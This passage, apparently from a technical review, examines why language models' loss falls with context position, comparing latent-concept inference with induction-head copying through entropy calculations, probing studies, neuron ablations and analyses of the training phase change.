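A predictor that knows the concept has the same loss at every position, so the token-loss difference is $\Delta_{50} - \Delta_{500}$, which is at most $\Delta_{50}$. With a thousand equally likely document types, the entropy is 6.9 nats and the difference is at most 0.14 nats. A difference of 0.4 nats requires at least 20 nats of entropy, or about 500 million equally likely types.

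| What the reader doesn't know at the start | Entropy (nats) | Difference between tokens 50 and 500 (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Which of 1,000 equally likely types | 6.9 | at most 0.14 |
| Which of 1 million equally likely types | 13.8 | at most 0.28 |
| Which of 500 million equally likely types | 20 | at most 0.40 |
| The values of 10 continuous properties | no finite limit | about 0.09 |
| The values of 44 continuous properties | no finite limit | about 0.40 |

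The last two rows use the $d/(2n)$ rule, which gives a difference of $\frac{d}{2}\left(\frac{1}{50} - \frac{1}{500}\right)$, or 0.009 nats per property.

Five hundred million types is more than the number of documents in many training collections. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) describes C4, a widely used collection, as coming from more than 365 million web documents. No model could learn so many types one by one. But 20 nats is only about 29 bits, so 29 independent yes-or-no properties, each equally likely to hold or not, would produce about as many combinations. Forty-four continuous properties isn't many either, since the frequency of every common word can vary between documents. The arithmetic is therefore evidence against a short list of languages and genres as the source of the 0.4 nats, but not against concept inference in general.

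Real tokens are not independent given the concept, which changes the result in two ways. First, the total budget still holds, but the evidence no longer has to arrive at a steady or falling rate. If documents tended to reveal their subject late, more of the budget could fall near token 50. Second, a predictor that already knows the concept can still improve with context by copying names, following an argument or keeping track of who is speaking, so concept inference needs to explain only part of the drop. If these other gains accounted for 0.3 of the 0.4 nats, the remaining 0.1 would require only 5 nats of entropy, or about 150 types.

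Scheibner and colleagues raise a related difficulty for the independence assumption. In their model, each document draws its words from one of many bags, and as the reader identifies the bag, the loss falls toward a floor, which is the loss when the bag is known. In their measurements the curve had not reached a floor on several kinds of text, so they conclude that the floor must lie below half a bit per character. At the 4.8 characters per token that they report for one model on C4, half a bit per character is about 2.4 bits per token, as if each bag held only about five equally likely tokens. No ordinary topic restricts a writer that much. Even when the reader knows the topic, much of the predictability of text must come from the order of its words and from links between particular passages.

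The drop could be larger if the model is not an ideal predictor. A model that gave each token's evidence only a third of its proper weight could have a total excess loss of up to three times the entropy. For 1,000 types, that would be almost 21 nats, enough for a drop of about 0.4 nats if the excess loss still fell steadily. A constant shortfall would not change the drop, because it affects tokens 50 and 500 equally. To enlarge the drop, a model has to identify the concept slowly but still do so by about token 500.

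### What the score leaves out before token 50

If the language and type of document are already clear by token 50, as Olsson and colleagues assume, the token-loss difference excludes most of the reduction in loss that could come from inferring them. In the German example, all but 0.02 nats of the excess loss is gone within ten tokens, so identifying the language contributes almost nothing to the difference.

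The same is true of slower inference. For a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1, the excess loss is 0.19 nats on the first toss, about 0.01 on the 50th and about 0.001 on the 500th. Around 95% of the drop happens before the 50th toss. If loss falls in a similar way during inference about documents, a token-loss difference of 0.4 nats would be the last, small part of a much larger improvement.

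Olsson and colleagues checked whether their choice of positions had affected the comparison between models. They replaced token 500 with token 8,192, the last in the context, and tried different earlier positions. The difference in loss between the two positions still varied only slightly from model to model.

Large models gain most of their early lead within the first ten tokens. Ten tokens offer very little to copy, so this lead must come mostly from something else. Olsson and colleagues suggest that large models extract a lot of information from the very early context, partly because they know more about the world and so have less to learn from it. This could mean that they identify the document type faster, or that they know grammar and common phrases better, which doesn't depend on any property of the whole document. The loss in the first ten tokens isn't enough to distinguish these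 possibilities.

Large and small models improve equally after token 50, but Olsson and colleagues note that a large model starts from a lower loss at that point, so a further reduction of the same size is probably harder. Two models could also achieve the same improvement with different mixtures of copying and inference.

A model can get a higher score by predicting early tokens badly. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compared a standard 3-billion-parameter transformer with two variants. One began training with four layers and grew by repeatedly duplicating some of them, while the other applied the same block of layers twice. The loss was averaged over tokens 40–60 and over tokens 490–510 to smooth out irregularities. Both variants improved more with context than the standard model, but they started from a higher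 loss, with the largest gap in the first eight tokens. The growing model's loss fell below the standard model's only after about token 1,000, and the looped model's never did.

### Measured position curves

Newer measurements cover more kinds of model and extend past the 1,024 tokens over which Kaplan and colleagues found their power law in 2020.

Scheibner and colleagues measured the loss of four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on English text. They measured position in characters to compare models with different tokenizers. On C4, the losses of three of the four models agreed almost perfectly beyond 1,000 characters, and the loss was still falling slowly near 10,000 characters, or roughly 2,000 tokens. It also kept falling on Wikipedia articles, but seemed to level off on poetry. If the loss on C4 keeps falling like this, inferring which of a few types a document belongs to can't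 be the main reason, since a reader would have identified the type long before.

They also found that, as the context grew, the model predicted an increasing share of tokens with near certainty, while its uncertainty about the rest declined slowly. The two changes contributed about equally to the fall in average uncertainty. The first can be only tentatively attributed to copying and the second to concept inference, because identifying a document's format can also make a token nearly certain, and approximate copying can raise a probability only slightly.

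*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* reports that the loss fell with context length $n$ as $n^{-0.325}$ on TinyStories, a collection of short machine-written stories, and as $n^{-0.265}$ on Wikipedia text. Doubling the context therefore lowers the loss by about 20% on TinyStories and 17% on Wikipedia. Under the $1/(2n)$ rule for continuous properties, doubling the context would halve the excess loss.

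That contrast may not rule out a fixed number of continuous properties, because the exponents describe the early part of the curve and the experiments effectively tested contexts of only a few tens of tokens. An exponent also depends on the level at which the curve flattens out. Suppose that a reader who knew everything about the document would still have a loss of 3 nats, and that 44 continuous properties were unknown at the start. The loss would then fall from 3.44 nats at token 50 to 3.04 at token 500. A power law drawn through these two points without allowing for the 3 nats would have an exponent of about 0.05, even though the loss above 3 nats falls as $1/n$.

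Very different models produced matching curves, which is the most useful result for comparing the two explanations. The models included several kinds of transformer, Mamba (which has no attention heads), and infini-gram (which predicts from counts of word sequences in its training text). Given enough training data, each model's loss approached the same limit, as expected if that limit is the actual uncertainty of the text given the preceding $n$ tokens. Any predictor close to this limit will have nearly the same position curve, whatever it computes internally.

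Riechers and colleagues name two ways the text itself could produce a power law. The first is inferring continuous properties from mixed sources, as with the coins. The second is nested structure, such as clauses within clauses, which can produce a power law even if all the text comes from a single source and there is no document type to infer. Natural language has both features. De Giuli (2026), in *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model*, combines them in a theory of randomly generated grammars and attributes the slow fall in language models' loss to uncertainty about the effective grammar behind the text. That is a form of concept inference, though the concept is far richer than a topic or genre. Copying could also produce a slow decline if the chance that a useful earlier passage exists keeps growing with the length of the text.

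The slope of the loss at a given position shows how far back useful information lies, provided that position itself doesn't affect difficulty. But documents often begin with titles and introductions, which can be easier or harder to predict than later text. *Forgetting Transformer* (2025) describes a dataset, LongCrawl64, in which randomly rotating every sequence removes this effect. If the loss at token 100 is then lower than at token 90, the ten most distant tokens must have helped. The slope doesn't show whether they helped by containing a name to copy or by revealing the topic.

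In their 3-billion-parameter models, Kapl and colleagues replaced the output of 9% of the attention heads with its average and measured how much this hurt prediction at each token position. For induction heads, the damage kept growing along the context, as one would expect if there is more and more to copy. For function-vector heads, which encode the task in a few-shot prompt, it largely leveled off. Removing a representation of the document type might have a similar effect, since the type is soon clear, but these heads were chosen for their effect on few-shot tasks and may have little to do with document types.

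### A sudden transition without induction heads

Riechers and colleagues also built a small artificial dataset to show why induction heads would be useful for mixed sources. Each sequence repeats a single name, "Mr. Dursley" in half of them and "Mr. Wonka" in the other half, with filler words in between. A reader can only guess which name will follow the first "Mr.", but after that the name is certain.

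The two concepts are equally likely, so by the entropy limit, not knowing the concept adds at most 0.69 nats of loss per sequence. An ideal predictor incurs all of this extra loss at the first name. The first name appears at different positions in different sequences, so the average loss declines gradually along the context even though the predictor identifies the concept all at once in each sequence.

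A two-layer transformer trained on sequences of 100 tokens learned to do this. It was uncertain at the first name and confident at later ones. Its training curves also showed a bump like the one Olsson and colleagues found in language models when induction heads form. Riechers and colleagues then trained a recurrent network, which, like an LSTM, has no attention heads. It went through a similar transition, and by the end of training its loss was very close to the transformer's at every position.

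The recurrent network can't have used induction heads, so neither the bump nor the final position curve requires them on this dataset. But the task is very easy, because there are only two possible names, both familiar from training, and a network needs to remember only one bit. An induction head that copies the earlier name would make the same predictions as a network that infers which of the two stories it is reading. Real documents introduce names that the model has never seen, and remembering which known story is being told would not be enough there.

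## Where a transformer holds its guess about the document

A transformer that infers which of two stories it has been given must store the answer, most naturally in the residual stream, a long list of numbers that it maintains for each token position. Every layer takes this list as input and adds to it. Unlike attention heads, a layer's neurons use only the list at their own position. Activations are the values that these components take on a particular text.

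If a transformer infers latent concepts, heads in its earlier layers should gather evidence from many tokens and write an estimate to the residual stream, such as the probability that the text is German. Later layers should then use that estimate to adjust their predictions. An induction head instead attends to one earlier place that matches the current token.

Finding such an estimate isn't enough to explain the position curve. Researchers usually look for it with a probe, a simple formula that predicts a property of the text from the activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but later layers might ignore it. To show that the model uses the information, researchers have to change the estimate and see whether the predictions change too. Even an estimate that the model uses at every token may not explain why the loss falls with position. If the estimate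 is already final by token 10, it can't contribute to the difference in loss between tokens 50 and 500.

### A neuron that responds to German

The best-studied case comes from Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023), in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*. They examined Pythia 70M, a transformer with 70 million parameters whose developers published snapshots from throughout its training. For every neuron, they collected 10,000 activations on German text and 10,000 on English text from the European Parliament, then trained a probe to distinguish the two languages using only that neuron's activations. The probe for neuron 669 in layer 3 did best, with an F1 score of 0.97 out of 1. The F1 score combines the share of German text that the probe identifies with the share of its "German" labels that are correct.

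The neuron affects predictions in several steps.

1. Earlier layers supply evidence that the text is German, and the neuron activates. Since a neuron sees only its own position, any evidence from earlier tokens must have arrived through attention heads. Quirke and colleagues concentrate on what happens after the neuron activates, which leaves open which heads do this.
2. The neuron's output directly raises the probability of common German tokens. Quirke and colleagues calculated this effect from the network's weights for 188 common tokens in each language. It was strong for the German tokens and close to zero for the English ones.
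3. Neurons in later layers recognize the start of a common German phrase and raise the probability of the token that completes it, but only if the German neuron is active. Quirke and colleagues call these phrases contextual n-grams, an n-gram being a sequence of *n* tokens. They worked with trigrams, which have three.

To check the third step, they drew 20 tokens at random from the 100 most common German ones and appended a trigram. Such a prompt has no topic or grammar, and the trigram almost never appears earlier in it, so an induction head has nothing to copy. The 20 tokens reveal little except the language. But the start of the trigram may also reveal the language, so the test doesn't show how much the neuron relies on the tokens before the trigram.

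Quirke and colleagues then ablated the neuron by fixing its activation at its average on English text. In the fully trained model, this raised the loss on German text by over 10%. The loss more than doubled on the 189 trigrams, which they had selected partly for their dependence on the neuron. They make no claim about n-grams in general.

They also separated the neuron's direct effect from its effect through later layers. To measure the direct effect, they ablated the neuron but held all later components at their values from a normal run. To measure the indirect effect, they left the neuron alone and gave the later components their values from an ablated run. Both effects were large on ordinary German text, but the damage to the selected trigrams came through the later layers.

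The model therefore contains a readable estimate of the language and uses it. Quirke and colleagues report only average losses, so their results don't show whether the estimate helps explain why loss falls with position. The 10% figure doesn't settle this, because an ablation can raise the average loss without changing the token-loss difference. In the earlier German example, each token supplied 0.5 nats of evidence on average, so forcing the model to be certain of English would raise its loss by 0.5 nats per German token at both position 50 and position 500.

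### How the German circuit formed

Around the tenth snapshot, the model learned to predict almost all of the selected trigrams, and many neurons that respond to German appeared. Quirke and colleagues counted 229 neurons that reached an F1 score of at least 0.85 at some point, but most stopped distinguishing the languages within about five more snapshots. Ablating most of the 229 had no noticeable effect on the loss. The neuron in layer 3 lasted, and its F1 score rose from 0.9 at snapshot 13 to 0.97 at snapshot 30.

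The model came to depend on this neuron long after the neuron formed. Ablating it raised the loss on German text by 0.4% at snapshot 20, but by over 10% at snapshot 100. For the trigrams, the effect was negligible before snapshot 30 and then grew gradually. Quirke and colleagues call the result a second-order circuit, a circuit that connects parts that had already formed separately.

The loss on the trigrams barely improved while this connection was forming. The large ablation effect therefore shows how much the finished model depends on the German neuron, but not how much the connection lowered the loss. Quirke and colleagues suspect that the connection reduces interference. A network can store more patterns than it has neurons by using each neuron in several patterns, which is called superposition. Unrelated text may then partly activate the pattern for a German phrase, and requiring the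 German neuron to be active would prevent this.

Only the connection formed gradually, though. The German neuron and the trigrams emerged during a short stretch in which the model's loss on English and German text also fell quickly. This stretch coincided with learning-rate warm-up, when the size of each update rises steadily at the start of training. Quirke and colleagues think the warm-up may partly explain why so many abilities appeared together. If so, two abilities appearing at the same time is weak evidence that one caused the other. This also matters for interpreting the phase change in which induction heads form.

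### Neurons for other languages and kinds of text

The German neuron is an example of what Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) call a context neuron. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, they searched seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and found other single neurons that respond to French, to code in the programming language Go, and to documents from the US patent office. These cover two kinds of latent concept, language and document type.

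Models use such neurons partly to interpret ambiguous tokens. Many programming languages have the keyword "return", but one neuron in the 1-billion-parameter model activates on it only in Go code. When Gurnee and colleagues set a context neuron to zero, the loss rose in the context it responds to and hardly changed elsewhere. As with German, the model used the information that could be read from the neuron.

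Ablating one neuron raised the loss on French text by 8% in the 70-million-parameter model but by only 0.2% in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The effect was 40 times smaller in a model with about 44 times as many neurons (524,000 versus 12,000), perhaps because the larger model spreads its estimate of the language over many neurons. Gurnee and colleagues also found signs that larger models split some broad features into finer ones, each with its own neurons. A test of concept inference in a current model would therefore have to alter a whole set of activations instead of one neuron.

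The neurons also don't exactly match the definition of a latent concept. The French neuron responds to French names in text that isn't French, and many of the code neurons don't activate on comments in code. A French name doesn't change the language of an English article, so the French neuron seems to track something more local than a property of the whole document. Gurnee and colleagues averaged activations over whole sequences when searching for these neurons and measured the damage from ablation per sequence, so their results don't show how early in a document the neurons' activations settle.

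### Small transformers that store a posterior

A neuron that responds to German text doesn't prove that the network stores a probability. To test for one, researchers need data for which they can calculate the correct posterior at every token. For *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained small transformers on text from hidden Markov models with three to five hidden states. With three states, the posterior is a point in a triangle where each corner represents certainty about one state. Each new token moves the point, and for one of the hidden Markov models, called Mess3, the reachable points form a fractal.

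A linear probe on the 64 numbers in the final residual stream recovered this fractal. When Shai and colleagues shuffled the posteriors among the sequences, the probe placed every point near the center of the triangle. The fractal was therefore not an artifact of fitting a flexible formula to many numbers.

The Mess3 posterior can be calculated from the next-token prediction, so the network might still have stored only that prediction. An experiment with a different data source ruled this out as a general explanation. That source has 36 possible posteriors, many of which give the same next-token prediction but different predictions further ahead. Distances between the network's internal representations matched distances between posteriors ($R^2 = 0.95$, where $R^2$ is the share of the variation that a fitted relationship accounts for) much more closely than they matched distances between next-token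 predictions ($R^2 = 0.31$). No single layer held the complete posterior, but a probe could recover it from all the layers together.

These experiments showed that the posterior can be read out, but Shai and colleagues say they did not test whether the network uses it for Bayesian updating.

*How attention gathers the evidence.* Bayes' rule updates the posterior one token at a time, whereas an attention head collects information from all earlier tokens at once. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out how one-layer transformers trained on Mess3 get around this. Attention produces approximately

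$$p(S_t) + \sum_{i=1}^{t} \bigl[\,p(S_t \mid x_i) - p(S_t)\,\bigr]$$

where $S_t$ is the hidden state at position $t$. The first term is the estimate before any text. Each token then adds its own correction, calculated as if it were the only token observed. The result isn't the true posterior, because it ignores how the tokens bear on one another, but the neurons after the attention heads reshape it into a close approximation.

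How much attention a token received depended almost entirely on its distance. Each step further back multiplied its weight by $1-3x$, where $x$ is the probability of switching to each of the other hidden states. With $x = 0.15$, that factor is 0.55. The theory also predicted that a single head would fail when $x$ is above one third, because the factor is then negative and attention weights can't be negative. One-head transformers did worse on such data, and adding a second head solved the problem. These heads differ from induction heads because they don't match earlier tokens to the current one.

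A network that infers a fixed concept, such as a document's language, has to gather evidence somewhat differently from the way the one-layer results show. The language doesn't keep changing as the hidden state of Mess3 does, so evidence about it shouldn't lose weight with distance. An attention head could weight all the tokens equally, but because its weights add up to one, it would output the average evidence per token. Later layers would then have to multiply this average by the number of tokens read to get the total.

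The earlier arithmetic suggested that a drop of 0.4 nats would require uncertainty about many properties, such as 29 yes-or-no ones. A posterior over all their combinations would take more than 500 million dimensions, whereas a separate estimate for each property would take 29 in total. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested which form small transformers learn when five hidden processes are combined into a single stream of tokens. A joint posterior needed 242 dimensions and separate estimates needed 10, and the trained networks used about 10.

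The separate estimates lose no information if the processes are independent given the tokens. When the processes were not independent, the networks still learned separate estimates first and only gradually added dimensions to capture the remaining dependence. A residual stream could therefore hold estimates of many document properties at once, as long as those properties are roughly independent. Experiments on artificial data cannot show whether it does so for natural text.

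### Inferred properties in large language models

More recent experiments look for similar estimates in models trained on ordinary text. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six open language models, including Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, sequences of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models. They had designed 30 of these sources, which are therefore unlikely to have been in the training data. Each language model had to work out which source it was reading and which state that source was in.

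Predictions improved quickly over the first 5,000 to 10,000 tokens and then leveled off. After token 15,000, linear probes could read out the posterior over the source's states, with $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99 at the best layer. Balcells and colleagues also altered the part of the activations the probes had identified. Predictions stayed about as good as the unaltered model's when the altered activations encoded a suitable posterior, but became much worse when they encoded an unrelated one. This is good evidence that large models both store and use such an estimate.

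However, the estimate concerns the current state of a source, while a document's latent concept corresponds to the source's identity. Balcells and colleagues suggest that the model has largely inferred the source by the time its predictions stop improving. If so, the probes that guided the interventions came from after that point, when most of the inference about the source was over. Early in the sequences, probes recovered only a coarse version of the posterior. This is consistent with the higher early loss but doesn't show which one caused the other.

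In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B sequences of whole numbers between 0 and 999, drawn from a bell curve whose mean and spread stayed fixed throughout each sequence. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions resembled the true distribution. A probe choosing among nine possible means was right 87% of the time in the first layer and 99% in the last.

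When the mean jumped from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers, the predicted mean followed quickly. The predicted spread widened and took about 300 tokens to return to the true value. A Bayesian who assumed that the mean never changes would have needed another 1,000 numbers just to reach an estimate of 500. The model's predictions were more like those of a Bayesian who allows for change or discounts old evidence, as was the case when Gupta and colleagues switched the coin.

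Sarfati and colleagues also tried to change the inferred mean. The activations for different means lie along a curve. Moving the activations in a straight line from those for a mean of 300 towards those for 700 produced predictions centered on 500, but with far too wide a spread. Following the curve kept the spread closer to the correct value. These activations came from the last layer, so the intervention is better evidence of how the model encodes its answer than of later layers using an earlier estimate.

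The latent concept closest to those in ordinary documents is a persona, which resembles an author's attitude. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) showed Llama 3.1 8B Instruct up to 128 questions about whether it would make a given statement, with answers that fitted a persona such as a narcissist. They then asked it further questions of the same kind. They also used activation steering. They took the difference between the model's average activations on two contrasting sets of text and added a multiple of it to the activations while the model answered.

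Their model of the results has the same form as the log-odds of German over English:

$$\ln\frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c' \mid x)} = b + a\,m + k\,N^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $c$ is the persona, $c'$ is its absence, $b$ is the log-odds before any examples, $m$ is the strength of the steering and $N$ is the number of examples. The constants $a$, $k$ and $\alpha$ come from fitting the data. Steering shifts the learning curve as a change in the prior would, so the model needs fewer examples to adopt the persona, or more if the steering opposes it. Predictions from this formula correlated at 0.98 with the model's answers at steering strengths that Bigelow and colleagues had left out of the fit. The exponent means the evidence grows more slowly than the number of examples, whereas under Bayes' rule independent examples would on average add equal amounts.

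The persona's answer was "yes" to half the questions and "no" to the other half, so the model could not have produced these results by copying the most common earlier answer or by favoring "yes". Later layers must combine the persona with the content of the question, so the model uses the estimate. But Bigelow and colleagues measured how the probability of the matching answer changed as examples accumulated, not how the loss on ordinary text changed with token position.

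### The missing measurement

None of these experiments measures how much of the position curve an inferred concept explains. Riechers and colleagues compared the curve itself with the one ideal inference would produce, but they didn't alter anything inside the networks, so a different internal process could have produced the same predictions.

For a direct measurement, researchers would run the model on a document and record its estimate of the latent concept near the end. They would then run it again with the estimate fixed at that value from the first token, leaving everything else, including the induction heads, free to change. Averaging each run over many documents would produce two position curves to compare.

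If the loss normally falls because the model is slow to identify the concept, the early loss should drop in the second run and the curve should flatten. If it falls because of copying, the curve should stay steep, since knowing the type of document doesn't supply a name that hasn't appeared yet. The share of the token-loss difference that the estimate explains would be

$$1 - \frac{L^{\text{fixed}}_{50} - L^{\text{fixed}}_{500}}{L_{50} - L_{500}}$$

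If fixing the estimate reduced the difference from 0.4 to 0.3 nats, for example, concept inference would explain a quarter of it.

Researchers could run a version of this with a small change to the German experiment, holding the neuron at its average on German text instead of English text and plotting the loss by position. The earlier calculation suggests that predictions would improve mostly in the first ten or twenty tokens, and that the difference between tokens 50 and 500 would barely change. To test that difference, researchers would have to hold constant the model's estimates of properties that take longer to identify, such as a narrow topic, and do so for many properties at once because each contributes so little.

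Several things could distort the result. The final estimate for a biography of Einstein might include his name, which would help the model predict "Einstein" at the start and exaggerate the role of concept inference. Using an average estimate from other documents of the same type would reduce this problem. In a large model, fixing one copy of the estimate might leave others free to update, which would make the role of concept inference look too small. The intervention could also disturb unrelated information, as the straight-line steering of the number sequences did. Researchers could measure this damage by using the same method to give each position the estimate it would have had anyway, which should leave the loss unchanged. Some heads may also use the inferred context to decide what to copy. Fixing the estimate would then change the copying too, and a flatter curve would reflect both effects.

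## The sudden change early in training and what could cause it

We can also compare the two explanations by looking at how models change during training. Most of the token-loss difference develops during a short period early in training, when induction heads also form. Olsson and colleagues called this period the phase change and made it central to their argument that induction heads produce most of the improvement in loss over a document.

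Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers and ran more than 50,000 ablations of single attention heads. The large models had 13 million to 13 billion parameters. The small models had one to six layers, and half of them were attention-only, meaning they lacked the layers of neurons that normally sit between layers of attention heads. The researchers gave six arguments that induction heads produce most of the improvement, and rated how strongly each one supports this claim. A dash marks an argument that they did not rate for models of that kind.

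| Argument | Small attention-only models | Large models |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads and the improvement appear together | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
| Changing the architecture shifts both | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
| Removing the heads removes the improvement | Strong, causal | – |
| Some induction heads match abstract patterns | – | Plausibility |
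| The mechanism ought to help with later tokens | Weak, mechanistic | – |
| Large models resemble small ones | – | Analogy |

### What changes, and when

Before the phase change, the token-loss difference was below 0.15 nats. Afterwards it was about 0.4 nats and stayed there for the rest of training. The change took place between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, a window that is perhaps 1–2% of a large model's training. In the small models it came at about 1 to 3 billion tokens, and one-layer models never went through it.

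Olsson and colleagues also compared the loss across all token positions. Before the window, it largely stopped improving around token 50, so 450 more tokens of context hardly helped. After the window, it kept falling through the rest of the context. During the window, some attention heads went from low to high prefix-matching scores. The overall training loss, which had been falling more and more slowly, briefly fell faster and left a visible bump in its curve. Because that curve averages over many thousands of tokens, a new skill such as arithmetic would barely affect it, so the bump suggests a widespread change in the model's predictions.

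A change in the training schedule could produce a bump too. Olsson and colleagues saw no such cause, but learning-rate warm-up in their small models lasted for the first 1.5 billion tokens, overlapping with the phase change. Warm-up may have helped several abilities to appear together in the model with the German neuron. But it isn't necessary for induction heads, which still formed in a distinct stage when Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model without a learning-rate schedule in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*. The choice of text doesn't explain the change either, since Olsson and colleagues saw the same pattern when they repeated the small-model runs on a dataset of books.

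To find out which predictions had changed, they compared the same model at the start and end of the phase change on the opening of the first Harry Potter book. Most of the changes were at tokens in repeated text, such as the examples mentioned earlier of "Dursley", which became easier to predict, and the first "Mrs Potter", which became harder. If the model had mainly become better at inferring the topic or genre, words that fit the story should also have become easier to predict at their first appearance.

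Olsson and colleagues describe the single passage as only an illustration, but they also compared losses more systematically. They recorded how the loss on 10,000 tokens, each from a different text, changed over the phase change. They then ablated one head at a time and recorded the effect on the same tokens. Removing an induction head tended to push the losses back towards their earlier pattern, as if partly undoing the phase change. There were exceptions, including a head in the six-layer attention-only model that developed late in training and had a similar effect when ablated, although it wasn't an induction head.

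### Making induction heads easier to form, and removing them

One-layer models show no phase change, but they differ from deeper models in many ways, so this is weak evidence about induction heads. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture so that a single layer could form an induction head.

A head decides where to attend by comparing a query, computed at the current position, with a key, computed at each earlier position. When a standard one-layer model reads A B … A, the key at B contains nothing about the A before it. The "smeared key" modification mixes the key at each position with the one before it:

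$$\tilde{k}^h_j = \sigma(\alpha^h)\,k^h_j + \bigl(1-\sigma(\alpha^h)\bigr)\,k^h_{j-1}$$

Here $k^h_j$ is the ordinary key of head $h$ at position $j$. Training adjusts $\alpha^h$, and $\sigma$ converts it into a share between 0 and 1. If the share is close to 0, the key at B is almost entirely A's key. A single head can then match the second A with that key and attend to B.

A one-layer model went through the phase change only when it had smeared keys. In a two-layer model, smeared keys made the phase change come earlier. The improvement in loss thus depended on how easily the network could form induction heads. Olsson and colleagues conclude that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large improvement, which does not rule out other mechanisms in bigger models.

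The ablations are the strongest evidence. Each one took two runs of the model. The first was a normal run that saved every head's attention weights, and the second set one head's output to zero while holding all the saved weights fixed. This measures what the head contributes through its output, apart from its effect on where later heads attend. In the attention-only models, induction heads appeared to account for almost all of the token-loss difference from the start of the phase change to the end of training.

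Removing heads to measure their importance works well in attention-only models because the heads' contributions are nearly additive. In models that also have neurons, removing a head can disrupt neurons that are merely adjusted to its usual output, and removing one of two heads that do the same job can have little effect because the other still does it. Olsson and colleagues call the evidence for models with neurons only suggestive.

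An ablation also removes everything a head does, which may include more than copying. In a comment published with the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, reported a test of this in two-layer attention-only models. He made an induction head attend only to the first token and to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current one. This restricted head recovered about 65% of the increase in loss caused by removing the head entirely. Adding matches on the last two tokens recovered another 10%. Roughly a quarter of the head's usefulness therefore came from something other than these exact matches. His figures are for the overall loss, not the difference in loss between tokens 50 and 500.

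### The weaker case for large models

Olsson and colleagues had only 14 or 15 snapshots of each large model, taken whenever the amount of training had roughly doubled. The window from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens is one doubling, so only about one snapshot falls inside it. Two changes that happen between consecutive snapshots look simultaneous even if one came well before the other.

They didn't run full ablations on these models either. Each head needs a separate run, so the compute required grows in proportion to the number of parameters to the power of 1.33. A model with ten times as many parameters would need about 21 times as much compute.

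Olsson and colleagues gave examples of induction heads with broader abilities. One head in the 13-billion-parameter model attended to the matching words when a sentence appeared in English, French and German. Another worked on lines such as "March fish: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number depended on whether the line combined a month or a color with an animal or a fruit. About 65% of this head's attention went to earlier lines with the same combination. Both heads also attended to the right place in repeated random tokens, which is the usual test for induction heads. Olsson and colleagues suggest that the heads use the same matching rule for repeated tokens and for these more abstract matches, and that earlier layers supply the rule with more abstract descriptions of the words.

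Such heads blur the boundary with concept inference because they use information about what kind of thing a word is. But they still match the current place to one earlier place that resembles it and don't pool evidence about the whole document. Two examples also give little evidence of how much of the average loss such heads account for.

The last argument is that the pattern is continuous across model sizes. Every model with more than one layer went through the same change, with similar token-loss differences before and after it, and no measurement suggested that a different mechanism takes over above some size. Olsson and colleagues think this is a reason for confidence but warn against extrapolating over several orders of magnitude. They also think the case for induction heads is stronger at the phase change than at the end of training, because the mechanisms could change while the token-loss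 difference stays constant. Yin and Steinhardt's later ablations extend the causal evidence to models with 7 billion parameters, though the margin by which induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads shrank as models grew.

### The bump in two stages

Hoogland and colleagues followed a two-layer attention-only model with 3 million parameters much more closely, saving a snapshot every 10 steps. To divide its training into stages without deciding in advance what to look for, they estimated the local learning coefficient, which is low if many small changes to the parameters leave the loss unchanged. They placed a boundary wherever the coefficient briefly stopped rising or falling, and then examined what the model had learned in each stage.

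| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model learned which tokens usually follow each token. |
| 900–6,500 | It learned common sequences of three and four tokens. |
| 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads began to form in the first layer. |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed in the second layer, and the token-loss difference rose. |

The first four stages appeared in all five runs with different random starting points. Each step used about 100,000 tokens, so the induction heads formed between roughly 0.9 and 1.7 billion tokens into training, which is within the range that Olsson and colleagues give for small models.

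The bump therefore has two parts. In the first, the network formed previous-token heads, which record which token came before. In the second, it formed induction heads, which use these records to copy, and later tokens became markedly easier to predict only in this part. We would expect this order if copying caused the improvement, because a previous-token head can't complete a repeated pair without an induction head to read its output.

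A bump in the loss can also occur without induction heads. Hoogland and colleagues also trained a one-layer model, and its loss showed a bump after about 900 steps, when it had learned pairs of tokens and was starting to learn longer sequences. They suspect that their small vocabulary of 5,000 tokens made the earlier plateau more prominent. The recurrent network of Riechers and colleagues is another example, since it has no attention heads.

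### What determines when induction heads form

If induction heads cause the phase change, whatever controls their formation should also control its timing. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2026), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained two-layer models with 50 million parameters on a billion tokens of web text. They varied the context length $C$ and the batch size $B$, the number of contexts that the model processes before each update of its parameters. They took the moment when the best prefix-matching score began to climb as the emergence point, and fitted a formula for the number of updates $U$ needed to reach it:

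$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

With 16 contexts of 1,024 tokens per update, this gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. Doubling the context length reduces the number of updates by about 35%, but each update then uses twice as many tokens, so the total rises by 30%. Predicted and observed numbers of tokens correlated at 0.986 across models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference.

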